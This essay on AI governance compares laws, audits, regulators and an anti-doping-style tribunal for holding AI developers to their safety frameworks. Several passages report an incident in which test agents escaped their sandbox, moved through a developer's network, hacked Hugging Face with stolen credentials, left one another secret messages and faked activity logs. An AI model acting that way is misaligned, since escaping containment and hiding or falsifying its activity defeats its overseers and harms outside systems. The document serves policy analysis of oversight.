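Illinois has the only AI law in the country that requires third-party audits, according to DLA Piper. The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, makes large developers hire an experienced, independent third party to audit their compliance every year. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Auditors get access to all necessary materials but must follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

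The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) sets up a voluntary pilot in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs to verify AI models of any kind. The provision takes effect in October 2027 and the pilot ends in March 2031. The scheme is much broader than frontier safety, since the risks it covers include personal injury, property damage and loss of privacy.

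A developer that earns verification can use it as evidence if a private party sues over injury or damage its model caused, provided the harm falls within the scope of the verification. It cannot use the verification in a case brought by the state. It also loses the benefit if it misled the IVO, acted recklessly or failed to make a correction the IVO required.

The act gives the IVOs more influence than Fathom's account of the pilot suggests. In that account, the state sets safety goals and the IVOs check whether products meet them. Under the act, each applicant proposes its own definition of acceptable risk, with measurements and targets, and the department decides whether to approve the application. As in the FRONTIER Act, private bodies would define much of the outcome.

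California's SB 813, which failed, would have offered a larger reward. The state would have designated private bodies to certify AI developers' products, and certification would have given developers some protection against claims for injury and property damage. Virginia has so far only ordered a study of whether a system of independent verification organizations (IVOs) would work.

| Scheme | Who takes part | What the auditor judges | After an adverse finding | Status |
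|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Large developers | Compliance with the developer's own framework | The US or a state attorney general may sue | In committee in September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO | The largest developers | Adequacy of safeguards, and compliance | Recommended corrections, or referral in an emergency | In committee in September 2026 |
| Illinois | Large developers | Compliance | The state attorney general may seek penalties | Enacted, with audits from 2028 |
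| Connecticut | Volunteers | Whether a model meets approved standards | The model may lose its verification | Enacted, with a pilot from October 2027 |
| California SB 813 | Volunteers | Whether a product deserves certification | The product may lose its certification | Failed |

The FRONTIER Act would probably displace the Illinois audits. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers over auditing, incident reporting or the disclosure of catastrophic risks. A *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind this clause targets. Connecticut's pilot might survive, since it doesn't oblige developers to do anything.

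### How much an auditor can vouch for

An audit can mean a week reviewing a company's documents or months examining its internal systems. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

At AAL-1, which matches the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system's properties. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and examines risks across the whole organization. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

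AAL-3 and AAL-4 would require auditors to take still less on trust, and at AAL-4 they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues think neither level is technically or organizationally feasible yet, and they call for research and trials to change that. Depending on the level and purpose of the audit, an auditor might need material such as a model's internal workings, training processes, records of how the company used its computing power, governance records and interviews with staff.

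These levels correspond roughly to different accusations. An AAL-1 audit could help establish whether a particular model crossed a threshold, if the company supplied the right model and complete test results. The auditor would need something closer to AAL-2 to find out whether promised safeguards were working throughout the company. Neither would reliably expose a developer that hid a damaging test result, so with today's methods a favourable audit is good evidence against carelessness but weaker evidence against fraud.

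Audits also go out of date. Developers keep changing their models and the software around them, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically if any of those assumptions stops being true. They would combine periodic studies of slow-changing matters, such as safety culture, with reviews after major releases and automated monitoring of the systems that change fastest.

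The supply of qualified auditors is another constraint. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimates that the delayed start in Illinois gives the field about a year and a half to build expertise. Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation programme and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the accountants of US public companies. The FRONTIER Act's IVO requirement would take effect up to a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first IVO able to take on a client, so it would never take effect if no applicant qualified.

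### Opinions and rulings

An auditor gathers evidence, compares it with a standard and gives an opinion, as an accounting firm does when it signs off a company's accounts. An adjudicator settles a dispute by hearing a specific accusation, letting both sides see the evidence and argue their case, and making a decision that binds them. An accounting firm can report that a company's accounts are misleading, but only a regulator or a court can punish the company.

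The exchange of letters under the FRONTIER Act resembles a hearing in that the developer can answer the IVO's criticisms, but the IVO also investigates the company, writes the criticisms, proposes the remedy and judges the reply. No accuser takes part, and the developer can reject the result. Brundage and colleagues similarly want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors. This is fair to the audited company but doesn't help a critic who reads the rules differently.

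If the FRONTIER Act had been in force in February 2026, an IVO could have examined the proxies that OpenAI used for long-range autonomy and questioned the experts who approved them. It could then have judged whether GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability with much better information than any outsider. It would also have had to report on whether OpenAI followed its framework, which would have required choosing between the two readings of the cyber safeguards. OpenAI could still have kept its own reading. The Midas Project would have received a redacted copy of the report but would have had no right to argue before the IVO.

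Connecticut's scheme comes closest to letting a private auditor make a ruling. An independent verification organization there can require corrections and suspend a model's verification, and a developer that refuses loses evidence that might help it in court. But only developers that volunteer face this risk, and the act doesn't require a hearing before a suspension.

Congress or the Under Secretary could make an IVO's corrections compulsory. People who understood the model would then make binding decisions quickly. But they would investigate, accuse and judge in the same case, after the developer had picked and paid them. A fair version would need a separate panel to hear the dispute, and that panel's work would not be auditing.

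The FRONTIER Act provides two ways to turn an IVO's opinion into a binding decision, but in both, someone other than the IVO decides. In an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce can issue a provisional order, and the developer can then demand a hearing. The Secretary must disclose the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it. This is adjudication, though the Secretary both issues the order and chooses the hearing officer. The issue at the hearing is whether the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could break a promise without creating such a risk, and the Midas Project's complaint was about missing safeguards.

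That complaint would fit the other procedure better. The bill requires large developers to "comply with" the frameworks they publish. The US attorney general, or a state attorney general who has opted in to receive reports, could sue a developer that didn't. A judge would hear both sides, possibly with the auditor's findings as evidence, and could impose a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day or order the company to comply. The Midas Project could not sue under the bill itself, so it would have to persuade an attorney general to do so, even if an IVO's report supported its complaint.

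## The case for regulators and courts

A private investigator sees only what a company agrees to show. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate only events between June 26 and July 13, although it had detected irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, the researchers also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards and response had worked, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. They could therefore explain the models' actions much more fully than the company's mistakes.

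Supporters of public enforcement want regulators and courts to make the binding decision. Officials with subpoena power can demand a company's records without its consent. A judge can bind a developer that never signed an accord or hired an auditor, and voters can replace the politicians who write and enforce the rules. The FRONTIER Act's auditors would also have strong rights of access, but only because a statute would create those rights and the government would punish a developer that refused them access.

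### How California turns a promise into a duty

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, places its main duties on large developers. These are companies that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, according to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

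The framework has to describe how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies, and how it reviews them before a release or extensive internal use. The law leaves the content to the developer. Skipping an outside test therefore breaks the law if the company promised one before every release, even if the model is harmless, but not if the company never made that promise.

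The law also forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. When they release a model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and how much outside testers took part. They can rewrite their frameworks at any time without government approval, provided they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

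Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under the state's law, of up to $1 million per violation depending on severity. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them with California's.

In a suit under SB 53, a judge would decide whether the developer had committed a breach. A judge would be well suited to The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, because it depended on the meaning of one row in a table, and judges routinely interpret disputed documents. The judge would have to rule on whether the developer had crossed its risk threshold only if the breach depended on it. But a judge can rule only if the attorney general decides to sue.

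The attorney general can learn about crossings that a developer misses or denies from employees who work on the risk of serious safety incidents. The law lets them report suspected violations and bars the company from retaliating. But Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing in August 2026 that "it's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reported.

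### What the law missed at Hugging Face

That hearing was about the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from launching cyberattacks. The models worked in a sandbox, a closed environment whose only outside connection was a service that fetched software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access. Then they broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers, partly with stolen credentials, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

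About 700 AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction, took part in the attack over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack before OpenAI had connected it to OpenAI's own testing.

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. An official from that office told the hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Three of the law's four categories of incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This category excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

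The fourth category may still have applied. OpenAI had designed its test to bring out hacking, not deception of OpenAI. In a report published after the hearing, METR found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. One could argue that this was deception outside any test for deception, and that a swarm of agents attacking another company demonstrates a higher risk. The state could answer that the agents were still inside an evaluation, or that the danger was far from catastrophic. SB 53 gives outsiders no way to make a court decide between these readings.

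Elected politicians deliberately narrowed SB 53, so accountability to voters does not guarantee a strict law. An earlier bill by the same author, Senator Scott Wiener, would have required annual outside audits. Eight members of Congress objected that its concerns were "hypothetical", and Newsom vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 left out the audits. According to a California Assembly analysis, amendments also limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million. Wiener told Mission Local that the vetoed bill would have covered the Hugging Face incident.

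### People v. OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident under two older laws. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, but not SB 53. *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability* (Lansing, 2026) quotes the state describing its aims as enforcing "California's consumer protection laws" and ending the nuisance.

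Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. He says that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. OpenAI had assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure sandboxes. Bonta says these assurances were misleading because OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and continued despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak.

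According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state also alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but admitted to investigators that there were more than 80. The true number may be higher, since Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of stonewalling his subpoenas.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and its stronger safeguards, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The claim that other labs face the same challenge is a weak defence, because a company can mislead the public about a problem its rivals share.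 The reports and safeguards are relevant to whether a court still needs to order changes, but not to whether OpenAI misled people before July.

The older laws give Bonta remedies that SB 53 lacks:

| | SB 53 | Unfair Competition Law | Public nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state must show | The developer broke its framework, misrepresented its compliance, or failed to publish or report something | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice | Interference with a right that the public shares |
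| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | $2,500 per violation by each defendant | None |
| Other remedies | None in the act | Orders to stop the practice and return money | An order to end the nuisance |

Bonta wants orders that would change how OpenAI tests its models, but SB 53 provides only for a penalty. The $2,500 figure can add up to a large total because California courts have sometimes counted each misleading communication as a separate violation. He could also use SB 53 within the unfair competition claim, because a breach of another statute can count as an unlawful business practice and SB 53 preserves remedies under existing law.

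The case is an indirect way to get a ruling on a safety framework, though. To win on deception, the state must show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead people. A court could find that they were without deciding whether any model crossed a threshold or which safeguards the Preparedness Framework required. It could also find that the testing was a public nuisance even if OpenAI had kept every promise. A victory for Bonta would establish that developers must contain their models during tests, but it might not clarify what their frameworks mean.

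Other officials could bring similar cases. On August 3, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen colleagues from other states told OpenAI to preserve its records of the incident and warned that failing to do so could lead to court sanctions. They also told it to stop such tests until it could show that it ran them responsibly. The Federal Trade Commission enforces a ban on unfair and deceptive business practices that resembles California's.

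Private groups can also sue. On November 12, a coalition of advocacy groups sued five leading AI companies to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). But private plaintiffs can use the Unfair Competition Law only if they lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. A watchdog like the Midas Project would find that hard to show, because its complaint is that a company took a risk with everyone's safety.

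### What the European Commission can do

The European Commission has broader powers over developers than any American regulator. It has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026 (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026). The Commission can demand documents from a developer and, if those don't settle the matter, evaluate the model itself. It can require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

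The Commission can also object to a weak framework that a company follows exactly, because the Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the large-scale risks those models pose. A California judge applying SB 53 could not do this. However, the Commission both investigates and decides cases, and EU courts can review its decisions only afterwards.

By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

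These cases may depend on the Act's research exemption. Some lawyers argue that it covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the Commission could order a finished model off the market but could do little about a test that went wrong. It would then have much the same problem as California, whose reporting rule also did not cover an incident that began in a test.

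### A federal examiner

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed one in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for the frameworks of a handful of developers. The standards would cover biological, nuclear and other weapons, hacking, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and autonomy, including loss of control. Developers could contribute evidence, but the regulator would decide, and no later standard could leave the public with a smaller margin of safety.

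Government examiners would check separately whether a developer follows its framework and whether the framework meets the federal minimum. Some would test models against the thresholds, and others would inspect the company's safety practices, much as the Federal Reserve permanently supervises the largest banks. ARI wants both because testing can reveal that a developer crossed a threshold and did nothing about it, and an inspection can reveal that it never ran a test. Neither failure appears in the public record when developers judge themselves.

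Private auditors could later take over much of the compliance work, if enough good ones emerged. The government would always judge whether frameworks were adequate, and it alone would impose penalties. Public officials would therefore keep the political choice about how much risk to accept, whereas the FRONTIER Act would leave much of that choice to the IVOs.

The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute left open what should happen while the evidence is inconclusive. ARI also addresses this, saying that if the adequacy of a safeguard is in dispute, the developer should halt further development or deployment until the dispute is resolved. That rule could have kept GPT-5.3-Codex off the market while someone examined its safeguards against misalignment. The rule would be very costly if any critic could trigger a halt, so a law would have to specify who can raise a dispute and how soon the regulator must settle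 it.

In an emergency, senior officials could immediately halt a model's development or recall the model from use. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. To uphold the order, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

Other proposals focus on checks before release. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, argues that every frontier model should have to pass a government-backed safety review first, as new medicines do. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) or licensed IVOs could run the review. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body modelled on FINRA. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of selling them in the United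 States, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy).

### Expertise and speed

Any of these bodies would need people who can test frontier models, and a growing majority of those people work for private companies. Nguyen and colleagues, two of whom held senior AI posts in US agencies, add that the science of such testing isn't settled. Test results carry uncertainty that testers don't report.

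More money would help. CAISI has a budget of $15 million, and Sexton wants Congress to give it at least $100 million a year. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Bonta's office in California has announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

A judge deciding whether GPT-5.3-Codex had crossed the High threshold would have relied heavily on each side's experts to interpret its mixed test results. But a judge can often decide whether a company breached its commitments using only the kind of facts courts establish in every industry, such as whether the company ran a promised test and who approved the release.

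Speed is a harder problem for courts and regulators. Bonta sued 118 days after OpenAI disclosed the hack, and a final judgment could take years. Astra went from first suspicion of a Critical rating to release in 27 days. Sexton acknowledges that agencies can be slow too, since the Food and Drug Administration can take years to make a decision while developers release new models every few months.

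By the time a court ruled on a release, the model would probably be obsolete. The ruling could still settle what the developer's promise meant for its next model, and a heavy penalty could deter other developers. But to stop a dangerous release, the state would need something faster, such as ARI's emergency order or a preliminary injunction, which a judge can grant before trial.

### Political independence

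The US government has shown that it can act fast. On June 12, 2026, it issued an export control directive that effectively suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide. In Sexton's account, another company had found a jailbreak and alerted officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities, but the government treated it very differently. Sexton asks whether the administration was inclined to punish Anthropic after the company's relationship with the Department of War broke down. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining its decision or what had made the model safe. ARI more broadly accuses the administration of regularly preventing releases on "unspecified criteria".

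This doesn't prove that politics drove the directive, and a serious jailbreak could justify an urgent response. But a government that gives no reasons cannot show that it treats rival companies alike. Under ARI's 72-hour rule, officials would have had to take their evidence to a judge within three days or let the order lapse, and a directive based only on one company's report might not have survived.

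Lawsuits by state attorneys general risk being politically motivated, since most attorneys general are elected and suing an unpopular company can help a campaign. In OpenAI's case the pressure came from both parties, since the fifteen attorneys general who wrote in August are Republicans and Bonta is a Democrat. None of them can punish the company without persuading a court. Political motives can more easily influence a decision not to sue, because no judge reviews it. Under SB 53, a developer that broke its framework could avoid a hearing if the attorney general was friendly to it.

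## The case for a separate tribunal on the anti-doping model

If a state attorney general decides not to sue a developer, nobody can appeal. In international sport, by contrast, when an anti-doping organization drops a case against an athlete, the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) and the federation that runs the athlete's sport can each appeal to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS). A similar tribunal for AI could hear accusations against any developer under a shared set of rules, and neither the developer nor any single government would control it.

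Nobody seems to have published a proposal for an AI tribunal based on anti-doping. The more common model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that many scholars and practitioners have proposed an equivalent for AI, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the nuclear and chemical weapons regimes the strongest precedents for enforceable commitments.

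The IAEA is a suitable model for an agreement between governments, such as one on how much computing power each may use. It is less helpful for a dispute over what one company promised, because its inspectors report on states and other states decide how to respond to a violation. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) leaves the question of how an AI inspectorate would handle disputes over non-compliance to future research. Anti-doping bodies settle such disputes regularly, and WADA reviewed about 3,000 cases a year between 2021 and 2024.

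Governments could combine the nuclear and anti-doping models, taking inspections from the first and hearings from the second. Microsoft's *Global Governance*, a collection of expert case studies, recommends asking which functions AI governance needs rather than which institution it should copy.

### Why sports bodies lost sole control

In July 1998, shortly before the Tour de France, French customs officers used their search powers on a car belonging to the Festina cycling team and found large quantities of banned drugs. The sport's own tests had missed the doping, and no Festina rider had tested positive at that point, according to DW's *What is WADA and why does it have an image problem?* (2025).

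The International Olympic Committee (IOC) decided the following month to call a world conference. Waddington and Smith argue in *The establishment of the World Anti-Doping Agency* that the IOC tried to manage the reform to strengthen its position as the world's leading anti-doping organization, and then lost control of the process. When the conference met in Lausanne in February 1999, governments vetoed an agency run by the Olympic movement and forced the IOC to share control, according to *Legitimacy and Field Configuring Events*.

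The governments objected that the IOC had a conflict of interest. It ran the Olympics as a business, and a positive test on a star athlete damaged the event it was selling. The Independent reported in *McCaffrey: White House want to work with IOC to fight drugs* that Barry McCaffrey, the White House's drug policy chief, was still complaining of a "fundamental" conflict that November. An AI developer has a similar conflict when it decides whether its own model is too dangerous to release.

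WADA was founded on November 10, 1999, with equal representation and funding from the Olympic movement and governments, according to the International Testing Agency (2021). Play True's *A New Beginning For Sport* (2003) reports that WADA's board accepted the first World Anti-Doping Code at a 2003 conference in Copenhagen, where 51 governments signed a declaration of support.

But the reform was only partial. The World Conference on Doping in Sport's *Lausanne Declaration on Doping in Sport* (1999) called for an independent agency to coordinate the fight against doping, but left first rulings under the "exclusive responsibility" of the federations, the national Olympic committees and the IOC. Sixteen years later, Canada's national anti-doping agency, the CCES, still objected to federations testing athletes and handling cases in their own sports, calling this "an extreme conflict of interest"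 in *Conflict of interest in anti-doping* (2015). Sport thus accepted outsiders' help in writing the rules and monitoring compliance first and was much slower to give up judging, and AI developers might well do the same.

### The path of a positive test

WADA approved the *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* in December 2025, and it replaces the 2021 version on January 1, 2027. Suppose that in the spring of 2027 a Canadian rower who competes internationally tests positive for a steroid.

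The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) wrote the rule against steroids, and it can ban any substance that meets two of three criteria: it could enhance performance, it could endanger health, or its use violates the spirit of sport. A Canadian rower accused of using steroids cannot argue at a hearing that they should be allowed. To amend the World Anti-Doping Code, WADA needs a two-thirds majority of its board, including a majority of the voting members from governments and a majority of those from the Olympic movement, so neither side can change it alone. Canada's anti-doping agency and the international rowing federation must copy the Code's most important articles into their own rules without substantive changes.

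Canada's agency, the Canadian Centre for Ethics in Sport (CCES), orders the test and collects the sample without warning, though the federation could also have done so. Top athletes have to tell the testers where to find them, and a total of three missed tests and filing failures within a year is itself a violation. The sample goes into two bottles, A and B.

CCES then sends the sample to a WADA-accredited laboratory, and the rower has no say in which one. The laboratory reports the steroid in the A sample but doesn't decide whether the rower broke the rules.

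CCES checks whether the rower had a medical exemption and whether the collectors or the laboratory departed from the required procedures. If it finds neither, it notifies the rower and imposes a provisional suspension at the same time. The 2021 Code required it to do so "promptly", but WADA concedes in the *2027 World Anti-Doping Code and International Standards Implementation Guide* that this often took a long time in practice. The rower can have the B sample analysed, and the suspension for the positive test ends if that analysis does not confirm the first result.

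CCES also brings the charge, because the organization that ordered the test normally runs the case. A rower who admits the violation and accepts the proposed penalty within 20 days has the ban cut by a quarter. Under the 2021 Code, early admission shortened only bans of at least four years, according to *The 2027 World Anti-Doping Code*, a summary of the changes by the law firm Bird & Bird.

CCES might instead want to drop the case, perhaps because several rowers had eaten the same contaminated food. From 2027 it must first ask an Independent Review Expert, a lawyer with long experience of doping cases, whether there are compelling reasons to drop it. WADA added this step after an independent prosecutor, Eric Cottier, reviewed its handling of positive tests by Chinese swimmers. CCES can ignore the expert's opinion, but if it does and CAS later finds a violation, CCES must pay the other side's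 costs and may face penalties.

If the rower contests the charge, CCES must provide a hearing before an impartial panel. CCES board members, staff and consultants cannot sit on the panel, and neither can anyone who investigated the case. The panel gives written reasons for its decision.

The rower, the federation, CCES and WADA can all appeal to CAS, which hears the case afresh. Athletes below international level must first use a national appeal body, and the 2027 Code gives them a new right to appeal to CAS afterwards. If CCES fails to reach a decision, WADA can set a deadline and then appeal as though CCES had cleared the rower. A final ban applies in every sport and every country.

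### Which of these roles exist for AI

| Role | In anti-doping | In AI today | State of the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-writer | WADA, through a board of governments and sports bodies | Each developer, within broad legal requirements | Combined with the developer |
| Tester | A national agency, federation or event organiser | The developer and outsiders it invites; the European Commission can also evaluate models | Mostly combined with the developer |
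| Laboratory | A laboratory accredited by WADA | The developer's staff, government institutes, and private groups such as METR and Irregular | Exists, without a common system of accreditation |
| Prosecutor | Usually the organization that ordered the test | California's attorney general and the European Commission | Exists in some places |
| Hearing panel | People who took no part in the investigation | A California judge if the attorney general sues; the Commission itself in the EU | Empty, apart from ordinary courts; combined with the prosecutor in the EU |
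| Appeal court | CAS, in international cases | California's higher courts and the EU courts | Exists, but no court covers every developer |
| Monitor of the whole | WADA | Nonprofits that publish scores but have no authority | Empty |

A developer writes most of its own rules, orders most of the tests and carries out many of them, whereas an athlete does none of these things. Licensed auditors would take over some of the testing, and stronger regulators some of the rule-writing and prosecution. But none of the laws or bills discussed so far would create a specialist panel to hear both sides of a dispute, or a body that checks whether everyone else in the system is doing their job.

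Anti-doping bodies also combine several roles. CCES orders the rower's test, chooses the laboratory, brings the charge and arranges the hearing. WADA writes the rules, accredits the laboratories, monitors the agencies and appeals against decisions it disagrees with. The system relies on three safeguards: the athlete holds none of these roles, investigators cannot sit as judges, and a separate court can overrule all the other bodies. A tribunal system for AI could probably allow similar combinations if it kept all three safeguards.

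### What a tribunal would add

A shared rulebook would be the largest change. Each company now writes its own thresholds, so a model's hacking ability could put it past the threshold at one company while an equally capable model stayed below the threshold at another. In a comment on penalties, WADA objects to similar inconsistency, writing that it is "simply not right" for athletes with similar positive tests to receive different bans because they play different sports, and that flexible penalties have often looked like a chance for some sports bodies to be lenient. Like compulsory membership of an industry self-regulator, a common rule would also protect careful developers from losing customers to careless ones.

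A common rulebook could keep up with changes in AI if, like WADA's, it left the details to documents that can be revised quickly. WADA began revising the 2021 Code in September 2023, received more than 5,000 comments and finished more than two years later. A benchmark adopted by that process would be out of date before it took effect. WADA keeps only the main principles in the Code. Its executive committee can revise the more detailed International Standards between editions, and can issue urgent technical documents that take effect on publication. An AI rulebook could similarly require developers to test for dangerous hacking ability before a release, and leave a technical committee to name the tests.

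Getting developers to agree on the principles would be harder. Even in sport, where nobody openly defended doping, the Lausanne conference ended without agreement on a uniform ban, according to The Irish Times' *New beginning for sport ends in old story*. The first Code followed four years later. AI developers still disagree about which abilities are dangerous and how much risk is acceptable.

A tribunal would also keep the judge at a distance from governments as well as companies. The IOC has argued that WADA must be "equally independent" of sports organizations and national interests, because even the appearance of a conflict of interest damages trust. The IOC had its own reasons for wanting to limit governments' influence, but its argument applies strongly to AI. Governments buy models for their armed forces, want domestic companies to win, and sometimes fall out with a particular developer.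 The US government lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 without explanation, which a tribunal required to publish its reasoning could not have done.

Because athletes accept the anti-doping rules as a condition of taking part in sport, a ruling can apply to them across borders. Most governments cannot sign the World Anti-Doping Code because it is a private document, so they support it through a UNESCO convention. A tribunal with similar backing could bind developers in California, London and Beijing, whereas a California judge would struggle to enforce an order in China.

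Sports bodies can require athletes to accept a tribunal because they control the competitions. A rower who rejects the World Anti-Doping Code cannot row at the Olympics, but a developer can release a model without anyone's permission. Governments would have to make accepting the tribunal a condition of something developers want, such as public contracts or the right to sell in a large market. The tribunal would therefore depend on regulators for its power, even if they had no say in its rulings.

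A tribunal's rulings could gradually make the rules clearer. CAS developed much of anti-doping law case by case, including the term "strict liability" for a violation that needs no proof of fault. Its panels also accepted that athletes who couldn't explain how a drug entered their body could, in theory, still show that they hadn't doped deliberately, but called this the "narrowest of corridors". WADA has now included this possibility in the 2027 Code, with examples of the scientific evidence an athlete would need.

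Nothing comparable happened after the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, because no judge chose between the two readings of the safeguard clause. A tribunal's ruling would have established what every developer with a similar clause had to do, or prompted the rule-writers to change the wording. But precedent would build up much more slowly than in sport. With perhaps a dozen developers and a few disputes a year, many questions might not come before the tribunal in a suitable case for years.

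### A developer as a national sports system

An AI developer resembles a country's whole sports system more than a single athlete, because it not only competes but also trains the model, runs the tests and writes the rules. The closest parallel in doping may be Russia, where officials ran a state-backed scheme and the national laboratory covered up positive tests. Catching individual athletes could not fix that system, because the people responsible for catching them were part of the scheme.

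National agencies, Olympic committees and federations sign the Code, which requires them to run adequate anti-doping programmes. WADA has a separate procedure for those that don't. It first sets a deadline for correcting the problem. If the problem remains, WADA publishes a formal notice proposing penalties, and the organization has 21 days to dispute it before CAS. Not responding counts as accepting the penalties. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act's routine procedure stops once an auditor has declared a developer's response inadequate.

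This procedure would have suited OpenAI's handling of GPT-5.3-Codex. An accuser in a case about that model alone might have had to show that it had long-range autonomy, which nobody had a robust test for. If the case had instead been about OpenAI's testing programme, a monitor could have treated the lack of a test as the problem and ordered the company to develop one by a certain date, without first proving anything about the model. The procedure could also cover cases where a developer never discovers that it crossed a threshold because it doesn't look.

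The 2027 Code also sets clearer standards for a national agency's independence. Nobody who helps run a national sports body or the government department responsible for sport may also help run the agency. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group would fail a similar rule because it is made up of the company's own leaders. After reports on the Chinese swimming case, WADA also added a provision to stop national agencies from unduly restricting tests by outsiders, according to Sport Resolutions' *WADA shares final drafts of the 2027 World Anti-Doping Code*. Most outside testers of AI models still need the developer's permission.

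The penalties for a failing anti-doping organization differ from those for an athlete. WADA can seek a fine, special monitoring, or a takeover of some or all of the organization's anti-doping work by an approved outsider, at the organization's expense. It can also ask CAS to bar a country from hosting events or displaying its flag. A tribunal for AI could put outsiders in charge of a developer's safety testing until the company shows it can run the tests properly. That would address the cause of the problem more directly than a fine, which the largest developers could easily afford.

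Delay would be a weakness of this model. If an organization disputes the notice, no penalty applies until CAS orders it, and an AI developer could release several models in that time. The tribunal would also need the power of provisional suspension used in athletes' cases, so that it could block the release of a particular model while it investigated the company.

WADA's rules suggest a way to restrict a developer without shutting it down. Before excluding a country's athletes because of failures in its anti-doping system, decision-makers must consider whether clean athletes could prove they are clean and compete as neutrals. A developer under investigation could likewise release a model if outside testers cleared it, but could not rely on its own test results.

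## Whether fault must be proved

A tribunal with the power to block a developer's releases would need to decide what an accuser has to prove. It might be enough to show that the company broke its promise, or the accuser might also have to show that the company was careless or dishonest. Anti-doping bodies use strict liability, which means they can find a violation without proof of intent, negligence or knowledge. They consider fault afterwards, when they set the penalty.

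### Violation first, fault afterwards

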